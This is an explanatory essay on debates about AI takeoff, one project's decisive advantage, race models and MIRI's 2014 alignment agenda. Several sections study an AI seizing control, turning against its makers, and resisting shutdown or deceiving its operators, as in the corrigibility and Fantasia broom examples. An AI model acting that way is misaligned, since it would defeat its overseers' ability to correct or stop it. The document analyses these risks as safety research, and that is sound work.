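Here *b* and *c* are the amounts of software and hardware that a unit of effort yields. If intelligence increases with *S*^α·*H*^β, where α and β measure the importance of each input, the AI does best by choosing *A* = α/(α + β). When the inputs are equally important, it spends half its effort on its own software at any fixed hardware price.

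Such an AI spends half its time working for customers but could still leave its rivals behind, because others can buy the same hardware but not its software. The amount of trade is therefore a poor guide to whether one project will win. It matters much more whether that trade includes the improvements that make AIs better at improving. Hoffman's model contains no rivals and assumes that an AI cannot buy software improvements, so it can't show whether the gains would stay private.

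### A worked example of spillover

Suppose two projects start with equal capability and one improves by 10% a month for 24 months. If none of its gains spill over to the other, and the other does not improve at all, the leader ends up 1.10²⁴, or about 9.8, times as capable.

Now suppose that the rival gains 8% a month by copying, buying and hiring. After 24 months it has multiplied its capability by 1.08²⁴, or about 6.3, and the leader is only about 1.6 times as capable. The rival is then four and a half months behind. At these rates it would take more than ten years for the leader to become 9.8 times as capable as the rival.

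These figures are invented, and the example leaves out most of what Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. It treats capability as a single number and includes only one rival, which does no research of its own. It has no capability threshold beyond which a small lead would be enough to stop everyone else, though Yudkowsky expected one. Most importantly, it keeps the leader's rate at 10%, while Yudkowsky's central argument was that the rate would rise as the AI improved.

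Even with complete spillover, faster growth can widen the leader's advantage if copying takes time. Suppose a rival copies everything six months late. If both projects grow 10% a month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.10⁶, or about 1.8. If growth speeds up to 50% a month and copying still takes six months, the factor rises to 1.5⁶, or about 11. Hanson's side of the argument depends on copying speeding up along with everything else. That seems plausible for software that a rival can download, but less so for discoveries that it has to steal or work out from a finished product.

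### From the goals of one mind to products, property and law

In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, Hanson asked which danger Yudkowsky had in mind. Project friendliness is about whether a race between developers will produce winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. Product friendliness is about whether the AIs will cooperate with their makers or rebel. Yudkowsky replied without hesitation that he meant the product.

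Hanson thought ordinary institutions could deal with much of the danger from AI projects. Rivals could merge, share information or buy shares in each other. He took the idea of buying shares from Imperial, a board game about the First World War. Its players are bankers who lend to the warring nations, so a player threatened by a country can sometimes buy control of it instead of fighting.

He also thought developers had fairly strong reasons to make products that would not turn against them. He expected them to fail mainly through overconfidence, which made the most overconfident developers the most dangerous. If everyone agreed that the problem was serious, developers would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow down enough to keep track of progress. He therefore saw spreading accurate beliefs as one remedy, perhaps through prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

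In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson also argued that AI developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they can pay for plausible damages, just as a neighbour should be allowed to keep pit bulls only if he can pay for the harm they might do. Insurers would then test for harmful behaviour and slow development where necessary. This approach doesn't cover a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Hanson partly recognised this, since he allowed that the developer of an extremely destructive AI might take into account more of the possible gains than of the possible losses, and that this could justify wider regulation.

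Yudkowsky thought these arrangements missed the hard part, which was still the mathematics of keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself. He also thought that testing a weak AI wouldn't settle how it would behave once it was strong, because the circumstances would be so different. Hanson asked why watching AIs develop slowly through near-human levels would reveal nothing useful about their later values. His question is a good one if development could be slowed at that stage, but Yudkowsky expected little chance of that.

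They also disagreed about what would protect people in a world of many AIs. Hanson relied on property rights and law, which AIs would need to keep the peace among themselves. He expected them to hesitate to destroy these institutions by robbing or killing humans. Yudkowsky thought it much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with each other than that humans would keep pace with AIs. Standard economics holds that even the least productive people can find work by specialising in whatever they do least badly, but he pointed out that this fails if dealing with them costs more than their work is worth. An AI thinking thousands of times faster than a person might never find it worthwhile to explain a task and check the result. It could then be easy and profitable for the AIs to exclude humans from the system.

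Hanson doubted that anyone could easily kill off one group while preserving the institutions that protected all the others. His argument is strongest if the same laws protect humans and AIs and nobody can change them for one group alone. Many legal systems have protected some people's property very well and other people's not at all, so shared institutions are a weaker guarantee than Hanson suggested.

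Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who would be responsible for making AI safe. In Yudkowsky's picture, nearly everything depends on the few people who design the first runaway AI. In Hanson's, developers share the work with insurers, regulators, courts and owners, and no one has to solve the whole problem in advance. Hanson warned that most people who thought an AI project could take over the world would see it as an act of war, however benevolent its goals. Yudkowsky objected that coherent extrapolated volition, his proposed goal for such an AI, was more like dividing a pie fairly than taking it all. Hanson replied that many people would still not welcome being under such an AI's control.

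Hanson's picture also leaves more time to prepare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and the effort could be put to other uses now. A researcher who expects one project to take off without warning cannot safely wait for that knowledge.

### Scoring the predictions

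Readers have since revisited the debate to judge who was right. About fifteen years after the first posts, one scored it by asking whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's followers would have been more surprised by what had happened in AI up to then.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first? | AI that people program | Computer copies of scanned human brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
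| Can systems share what they have learned? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| What drives progress? | Mostly better algorithms | Mostly more hardware and content | Hanson on hardware |
| How much does accumulated human knowledge matter? | Little, given the right architecture | A great deal | Unclear |
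| How many insights are missing? | A few deep ones | Many, mostly small | Unclear |

The scorer put Hanson slightly ahead overall but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for him.

Hanson's prediction about standardisation has held up best. By 2023 most leading systems were neural networks, many of them built on a single design called the transformer, and improvements to the transformer helped with speech, images and text. It is less clear who was right about whether systems could share what they had learned. Critics objected that developers mostly train new models from scratch. Averaging the internal settings of two models can combine their abilities, but usually only if both began as the same partly trained model. But hobbyists had been improving small models by training them on text written by GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. This method avoids the obstacle Yudkowsky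 described because it does not require access to GPT-4's inner workings.

Critics also disputed who had been right about hardware. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have learned more from a few modern papers than from a shipment of modern chips. Yudkowsky had made a rough guess in 2008 that a mind of about human ability could run on a desktop computer of the day. The breakthroughs of the following years used far more computing power, but this is evidence of how much human researchers needed, and his guess was about what is possible with better ideas.

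The evidence is mixed on how much AI systems need human knowledge. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as support for his view. Hanson thought it counted for very little, because he had always expected narrow tools to manage without much content. Language models are far more general, and developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. This fits Hanson's emphasis on content, although the models learn from the writing, whereas Cyc's makers entered facts by hand.

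Some commenters doubted that anyone could score the debate fairly, since people still disagree about what several of the predictions meant. Yudkowsky wrote down some outcomes that would count against him. He thought it unlikely that programmers with only partial insight would smoothly improve an AI to average human ability while it contributed little to its own improvement. If that happened, he said, it would count against him to some degree. The language models of 2023 had developed in much this way, though they had not matched people at everything. He more firmly ruled out an AI continuing to improve smoothly past the cleverest humans without an intelligence explosion.

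The shared designs are evidence against the barrier that Yudkowsky stressed in 2008, but in his 2013 scenario leading projects also kept their research secret. A company can use the same kind of model as its rivals and still not publish what makes its version better. The gaps between laboratories are therefore a more direct test of spillover than the similarity of their designs.

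## Bostrom's account of how a lead becomes decisive

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argued about what would make one project's lead grow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked when a lead would let its holder take control of the world. He thought this depended on how long the takeoff lasts and how far behind the nearest competitor is. In his account, one project wins if the takeoff is short compared with the usual gap between competitors.

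### How fast a system improves

Bostrom models the improvement of an intelligent system with a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the useful effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If optimization power doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. The formula is true by definition, so Bostrom's argument depends on how he expects each quantity to change. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, set out his reasoning step by step in *Superintelligence 6*.

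Bostrom thought recalcitrance was high for most ways of raising intelligence. Better diet and public health soon stop making people smarter, and all the effort to improve organizations makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. AI might be much easier to improve. A project can buy more hardware, and a machine that reads quickly could absorb much of what people have written. Finding a single missing insight might also make everything else work at once.

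Bostrom expected optimization power to rise as well. A human-level AI would attract money and researchers. Later it would reach what he called the crossover, after which its own work would drive most of its further improvement. From then on, each gain in intelligence would also increase the effort going into the next one. He concluded that a takeoff lasting from minutes to years was likely, though he did not rule out a slower one.

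The feedback does not guarantee an explosion. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* analyzes the period after the crossover, when optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence, *I*.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Linear | Twice as long as the last |
| Stays constant | Exponential | The same as the last |
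| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Goes to infinity in a finite time | Half as long as the last |

Bostrom's example of increasing returns was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. He acknowledged that chip makers were also spending more and more on development. The trend therefore doesn't show that chips became easier to improve.

Grace did not think the argument for a fast takeoff held up. She most doubted the claim that progress would already be explosive before the crossover, or that the crossover would come soon after human level. In her example, if Google's engineers make search 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, Google saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. A company would have to supply nearly everything its own staff use before this feedback mattered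 much.

She also looked for evidence that extra effort speeds up research. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but the measures of progress she found were surprisingly unrelated to it. This is only one technology, and she had not studied the figures closely. Members of the reading group added that the easy gains Bostrom described would probably be gone by the time an AI reached human level, because its developers would already have used plenty of hardware and most of the text on the internet to get it there.

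### The length of the lead against the length of the takeoff

In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's fifth chapter, Grace (2014) writes that Bostrom expected a project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world completely, if its lead in capability over everyone else became large enough. A fast takeoff would widen that lead, while the spread of ideas would narrow it, as would governments regulating the leader or seizing its winnings.

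Bostrom looked at past technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and space flight, and found that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, for instance, and the United States launched its own in January 1958. If an AI takeoff lasts days, a project with a lead of months or years will probably complete its takeoff before any other project starts one. If a takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

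Some simple arithmetic makes the comparison exact. Suppose a rival follows the same curve as the leader, a time *L* behind, and capability doubles every *d*. The leader has completed *L*/*d* more doublings than the rival, so it is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). A lead of 13 weeks is then worth very different amounts:

| Time for capability to double | How many times as capable the leader is |
|---|---|
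| 52 weeks | 1.2 |
| 17 weeks | 1.7 |
| 4 weeks | 9.5 |
| 1 week | 8,192 |

The large figures depend on the rival staying 13 weeks behind while everything else speeds up. Faster copying would shorten that delay. If the doubling time falls from 17 weeks to one week and the delay falls in proportion, to a little over five days, the leader is still only 1.7 times as capable as the rival.

Fast growth also has to last. If capability doubles every week but growth stops after five doublings, the leader can be at most 2⁵, or 32, times as capable as its rival. It reaches that peak in week 5, the rival starts to grow in week 13, and by week 18 the rival has caught up. The leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into permanent control before then, while the rival and its government did nothing to stop it.

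Bostrom argued that a rival could begin its own takeoff before the leader had finished and still end up far behind. This can happen if growth accelerates, for example because recalcitrance is falling. Suppose the first doubling takes 52 weeks, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the rival is again 13 weeks behind. After a year, the leader is at 2 times its starting level and the rival is at 1.6. The leader's curve goes to infinity in week 104. One week earlier, the leader is at 104 times its starting level and the rival is at about 7.4, so the leader is 14 times as capable. No real system could follow this curve to infinity, but the rival falls behind long before that point.

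### From an advantage to a singleton

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. It need not be an AI; Bostrom's examples include a democracy, a tyranny and a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton if it chose to.

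Readers in Grace's group discussed whether the United States had such a choice after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs but did not try to dominate the world. One thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to use its advantage, partly because it might accept more risk. A government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed. An AI that cared only about the expected total of what it valued might accept, if ruling the world would let it shape the whole future. A human group also has to worry that its members will disagree or defect, but an AI might be able to solve this problem among its copies.

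### A race with many runners and one winner

The year before the book appeared, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how competition might affect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

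A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is high, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting its precautions.

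Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues considered this close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

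Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s*·*e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. At the equilibrium, the gain equals the loss:

ε·*s*·*e*/μ = ε/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*e*·*n*)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80%.

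Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. With μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, a team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to 1. A larger lead therefore allows more caution. A leader 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1, and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

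More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams and reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also suggested directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. Their advice on information was less clear because secrecy can reduce the risk in some cases but also makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

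The model has several competitors but one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. This fits Bostrom's picture, in which the first powerful AI determines the outcome. If ten laboratories each released a dangerous system, the precautions of all ten would matter. If each system independently had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%.

Later researchers dropped some of the model's simplifications. *IAEA Solution* (2022) classes it as a static model with a finite, known endpoint, and instead analyses how a leader might share some of its advances in return for a laggard's restraint. Whether such a deal can work depends on the gap between them, which under some conditions must be neither too small nor too large. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a laggard sometimes avoids cutting corners. A laggard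 that has little capability, or whose hostility with the leader is only moderate, takes up a risky technology only if it manages to draw level.

### Control, misuse and races

Bostrom shared Yudkowsky's main worry about how to control a single superintelligence. He asked whether people could build a seed AI with starting conditions that would make an intelligence explosion survivable. Building such a seed AI is a task for the leading project, above all its technical staff.

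Even if they succeed, someone might misuse the AI. Bostrom distinguished the people who work on a project from the people who control it. If the ideas and tools needed for AI are mostly public, a small team might be able to finish the work, but a company or government might own the result. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could help them rule everyone else. Bostrom regarded a stable, repressive world government as a catastrophe in its own right because it might be permanent. Better engineering would not remove this risk, so safety also depends on who sponsors the project.

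A race creates a problem that no team can solve alone, because a team that becomes more careful may lose to one that does not. States have more power to intervene, and Bostrom expected those that foresaw an intelligence explosion to monitor the leading projects or take them over. He thought they could watch a large project fairly easily but might miss a small one that had been secret from the start. Firms and academics might also resist the idea that their research was dangerous. Bostrom noted that a government can nationalize the most successful projects more easily than it can ban all of them. A member of Grace's group worried that this would encourage states to join the race.

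International collaboration would reduce the number of competitors, but it is hard to achieve. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because communist countries could expect to be outvoted at the United Nations. AI might be even harder to share safely. A country that leaves a joint nuclear project needs its own reactors and fissile material, but the same member of the group noted that a country leaving a joint AI project might only need to steal some files.

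Bostrom later wrote about such questions with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn (2016). Their paper lists considerations that should carry extra weight in policy on superintelligent AI, whatever the reader's political position.

### Does a lead in capability bring domination?

In a reply to Bostrom's fifth chapter, written for Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread to the whole world, or at least to a whole country or wartime alliance. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it generally earns more by selling or leasing the technology. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the arithmetic above, a 13-week lead comes close to that figure if capability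 doubles every week, but falls far short of it if capability doubles every 17 weeks.

One reader thought Christiano's standard was too high, because a project could seize power without outproducing the rest of the world. It might only need to defeat the main armies, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than to let it rob them.

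The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the closest historical test. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Other readers objected that disease and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too, since it could advise one side in a war and end up in charge. His reply makes domination by a small force more plausible, but it also means that the outcome depends on how divided the defenders are, which figures for relative capability don't include.

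Rivals might unite against a leader, and Kokotajlo reports the common view that such coalitions would cancel out the leader's technological advantage. But they are hard to form. The second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the most powerful one together, yet they rarely try. A rival that believed Bostrom's argument would have a stronger motive than usual to act against the leader, because it would expect to lose everything if it waited. It might attack early, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

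There may also be no single party that dominates. Grace pointed out that copies of one AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still work for thousands of different customers. AI would then do most of the world's work without anyone having taken control of the world. Cotton-Barratt and Ord allow for this in their account of takeoff, which can end either when one AI far exceeds human abilities or when AIs do almost all productive work.

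Most of these objections are weaker if the takeoff is fast enough. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* says Bostrom expects a decisive advantage mainly because a fast takeoff would leave existing institutions no time to respond. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* accepts that a six-month lead could then become overwhelming overnight, but questions whether a takeoff would be that fast, since AI developers are often short of computing power. The argument that the leading project would dominate therefore depends on a fast takeoff, and Grace had found the case for one weak.

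In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), the Finnish AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala argued that it may be unwise to look only at AIs that could dominate the world, because a less powerful one could still cause a catastrophe. An AI that destroyed both civilization and itself would never have had a decisive strategic advantage. He proposed the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society".

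How much capability this takes depends on the world's defences. An AI that can design a dangerous virus is a greater threat where vaccines are slow to arrive. Causing a catastrophe may not take superhuman intelligence, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal can already do it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, which defines Bostrom's term, similarly says that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from any attack.

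Competition could lead an AI to act sooner. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, suggested that an AI might turn against its makers just to gain more freedom to act or enough strength to resist more powerful AIs, without hoping to rule the world. Such an AI might launch a plan too early, fail to take over, and still kill hundreds of millions of people.

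Power can also pass to AIs without a takeoff. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four routes to a decisive advantage. In one, AIs gradually make up more of the economy, which gives people stronger reasons to develop more of them and to hand over more control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a path without a takeover, in which many smaller disruptions build on one another until society can no longer recover.

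These points weaken Bostrom's reason for concentrating on the leader, though they don't refute his account of how one project could come to dominate. An AI without the lead it would need to dominate its rivals can still cause a catastrophe, so the project in fifth place may have to be as careful as the project in first.

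## MIRI's 2014 technical agenda

In Bostrom's account, the leading project has to work out how to control a superintelligent AI. In December 2014, MIRI published a plan for that research, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They chose six research topics because they expected work on them to make such a system easier to design. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists a supporting paper for each topic.

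A revised version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), has the same report number. MIRI announced the new title only in July 2016, to distinguish the agenda from a second one on machine learning. The two versions have much the same technical content, but their passages on competing teams differ.

### Three challenges and four tests

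Soares and Fallenstein set designers three challenges. The first is to build an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach goals) that reliably pursues the goals they give it. The second is to specify beneficial goals formally. The third is to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers improve it, because the first version will contain mistakes.

MIRI did not think testing alone could establish any of this. In an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002, a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution, and a superintelligent system might find far stranger ones after passing all its tests.

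Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal account of the problem before anyone built the system. They used computer chess as their example. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible games. No computer can finish that search, but Shannon's description gave programmers a standard for practical programs to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought general intelligence still lacked such a description.

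| Topic | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | How can a system reason about a world that contains it, and recognise its goals there? | A system that values diamond has to identify diamond even if its theory of atoms turns out to be wrong |
| Decision theory | How should a system evaluate actions that it will not in fact take? | Playing against an exact copy of itself, it should allow for the copy making the same choice |
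| Logical uncertainty | How should it assign probabilities to conclusions it has no time to work out? | It knows every part of a complicated machine but not where a ball will come out |
| Vingean reflection | How can it reason reliably about a system smarter than itself? | It has to decide whether to build a successor |
| Error tolerance | How can people correct a system that has reasons to resist? | It has to leave its off switch alone |
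| Value learning | How can it learn what people intend? | After training on happy people, it might build simple puppets that look happy |

Each topic had to pass four tests. It had to be tractable, with concrete open problems that researchers could start on at once. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out program verification. Soares and Fallenstein considered verification crucial, but many people were already working on it. The topic had to help make systems aligned rather than just more capable. It also had to be work that people could not safely delegate to AI. Soares and Fallenstein expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later research, so they thought people should concentrate on what had to be right before anyone could trust those systems.

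The topics meet the test of focus less clearly than they meet the other tests. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that a good theory of decisions or logical uncertainty might help people build any intelligent system, but argued that it would help far more with aligned ones. However, they published their work, so a careless team could use it too.

### A system that has to trust its successor

Vingean reflection is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of anything smarter than they are. A system deciding whether to build a smarter successor has the same difficulty. If it could predict everything the successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore needs general reasons to trust the successor that don't depend on predicting each of its actions.

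Soares and Fallenstein studied this problem in formal logic, where a system can be as certain as possible. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved, in a logical system *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering a faster and cleverer successor that will follow the same rule and use the same *T*. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
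2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The AI needs a general argument of this kind, but it has to prove step 2 within *T*. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If *T* is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* also proves *S*.

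To see why, let *S* be "pressing this switch is safe", and suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true".

1. A method due to Kurt Gödel produces a sentence *L* that refers to itself. *L* is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *S* is true".
2. If *T* proves *L*, it can also prove that it has done so. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *S*. So *T* can show that if it proves *L*, it proves *S*.
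3. By the starting assumption, if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true. So *T* can show that if it proves *L*, then *S* is true.
4. But this is what *L* states, so *T* has now proved *L*.
5. From steps 3 and 4, *T* proves *S*.

The argument does not depend on whether the switch is actually safe, so an AI that trusted all of its own proofs in this way could "prove" any action safe, including a catastrophic one. If *T* is consistent, it allows the trusting step only for actions it already proves safe, so the AI must again check the successor's actions one at a time. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

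An AI can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger logic than its successor's, one that adds the assumption that *T*'s proofs are reliable. But the successor must then give the system it builds an even weaker logic, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that the problem might seem peculiar to formal logic, since practical systems have to reason with probabilities, but replied that many of the same obstacles had appeared in early probabilistic logics. They also thought an AI might use something close to proof for its most dangerous decisions, as engineers do for autopilot software. Work on simplified models had produced partial solutions. Löb's theorem is proven, but it matters to real AI only if systems judge their successors by something like proof. The broader question of how a system can justify trusting a more intelligent one arises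 whatever kind of reasoning it uses.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on how well the original system reasoned about those modifications. If the first system judges successors by a faulty standard, it may approve a second system with the same standard, which then uses it to judge a third.

This is the seed AI of Yudkowsky's early papers, but the argument doesn't require a single project. Ten laboratories, each with its own self-modifying system, would all face the Löbian obstacle. But Soares and Fallenstein leave out the possibility that someone outside the chain, such as another laboratory, might examine a successor before it ran. This omission makes most sense if one system is far ahead of everything else, but they never state that assumption.

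### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Programmers can correct an ordinary AI system by shutting it down and changing its code. A superintelligent system might have copied itself to other hardware or built other agents before anyone tried to shut it down. It would also have a reason to resist correction, because almost any goal is harder to achieve if someone replaces it with a different one. Soares and Fallenstein called a system corrigible if it reasons as though it may be incomplete and dangerously flawed, and so allows people to correct it.

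MIRI rejected two simple solutions. A system that was uncertain about what is right and learned it from people would still resist changes to the rules by which it learns. A system penalised for deception would look for deceptions that its designers' definition failed to cover. MIRI wanted a system with no incentive to deceive.

They studied a simplified version of the problem, called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the press. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) explained the difficulty using the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron in *Fantasia*.

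Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Even with this seemingly modest goal, a broom that is 99.9% sure of success can raise its expected score by fetching more water. It also has a reason to avoid being shut down, because that would lower its expected score.

The obvious repair is to change the broom's goal when someone presses the button, so that it scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed it and 1 for suspending itself if somebody has. If the broom has a 90% chance of filling the cauldron and a 99% chance of suspending itself correctly, its expected score is 0.90 without a press and 0.99 with one, so it gains by tricking someone into pressing the button. If suspension were the harder task, it would gain by keeping people away from the button.

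A further repair, based on an idea of the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, cancels the difference by deducting 0.09 from the score after a press. The broom then expects 0.90 either way, so it has no reason to influence the button or to protect it. Soares reported that such a system behaves as if the chance of a press were zero. It might therefore approve a software update that deleted the button's code, or build helpers that ignored the button.

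Soares wanted a method that would let an operator switch a system between its normal goal and suspension, give the system no incentive to control which one is active, and give it an incentive to keep its ordinary work from accidentally disabling the switch. In 2017, he knew of no one who had met all three conditions at once.

The third condition matters most for a system that rewrites itself or builds others, because a successor without a working button cannot be corrected even if the original could. Like the Löbian obstacle, this problem concerns one system and its descendants, and it would arise in every laboratory that built such a system. The number of laboratories would matter after a failure, because if several had systems of similar strength, they might be able to contain a single incorrigible one. Soares and Fallenstein don't discuss that possibility.

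### Competing teams and concentrated power

Soares and Fallenstein do not argue in either version of the agenda that only one project will reach superintelligence. They usually write about "the agent" and its programmers or operators, but researchers often use the singular to state a general problem. The passages about people are better evidence of what Soares and Fallenstein expected, and some of these changed in the revision.

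| Subject | December 2014 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Where mistakes are inevitable | In the initial version of the agent | In early AI systems |
| If capability arrives before the theory of alignment | Teams may have dangerous incentives to cut corners or take risks | People may build powerful AI long before they have the tools to use it safely |
| The intelligence explosion | In the main text | In a footnote |
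| Operators with total control | A moral hazard, because a few people would have unprecedented power | The same |
| Whose interests the AI should also serve | Those of all humanity, perhaps all sentient life | The common interest of others |

The sentence about teams cutting corners cites Bostrom's book and is the clearest sign that Soares and Fallenstein had a race in mind. They concluded from this only that researchers should work on tools for alignment in particular. They did not propose research on how to slow a race or how to keep cautious teams from falling as far behind.

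The revision still describes the danger but no longer mentions competitors. Soares and Fallenstein gave no reason for the change, and it doesn't show that they had stopped expecting competition. Other edits do not all favor the same picture. The phrase "early AI systems" allows for more than one system, but the revision also changes agents' "great" ability to control the future to a "dominant" ability to determine it.

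The passage on power is closer to the single-project picture, because a few operators can have total control over humanity's future only if nobody else has a comparable system. Soares and Fallenstein treated concentrated power partly as a design problem and recommended designing the AI to serve people besides its operators, but they set most of the ethical questions aside. In his 2017 talk, Soares explained why he did not start with the danger that the wrong people might build AI first. He thought even well-meaning people did not yet know how to get good results from a very powerful system, so it made little difference who had one.

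### Theorists ahead of the field

Soares and Fallenstein wanted the theory to be ready before anyone knew how to build the system. They did not expect ordinary AI research to produce that theory in time, because developers might succeed with rules of thumb without understanding why they worked. This left the work to a few theorists, many of them at MIRI, who could start without knowing whether superhuman AI was ten or a hundred years away.

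An early reader objected that safety and capability have to develop together. The reader argued that engineers knew the basic laws of physics long before they could build large bridges or aeroplanes, and still needed experiments to do so. Human brains also manage without explicit solutions to the agenda's problems, so the reader thought general intelligence might be just a large collection of learned shortcuts. A defender of the agenda accepted that experiments would be necessary but thought researchers could learn little from existing systems because they were too unlike general AI. He also asked what the shortcuts were supposed to achieve. He argued that if nobody could describe a reliable general intelligence even with unlimited computing power, people were still confused about the problem.

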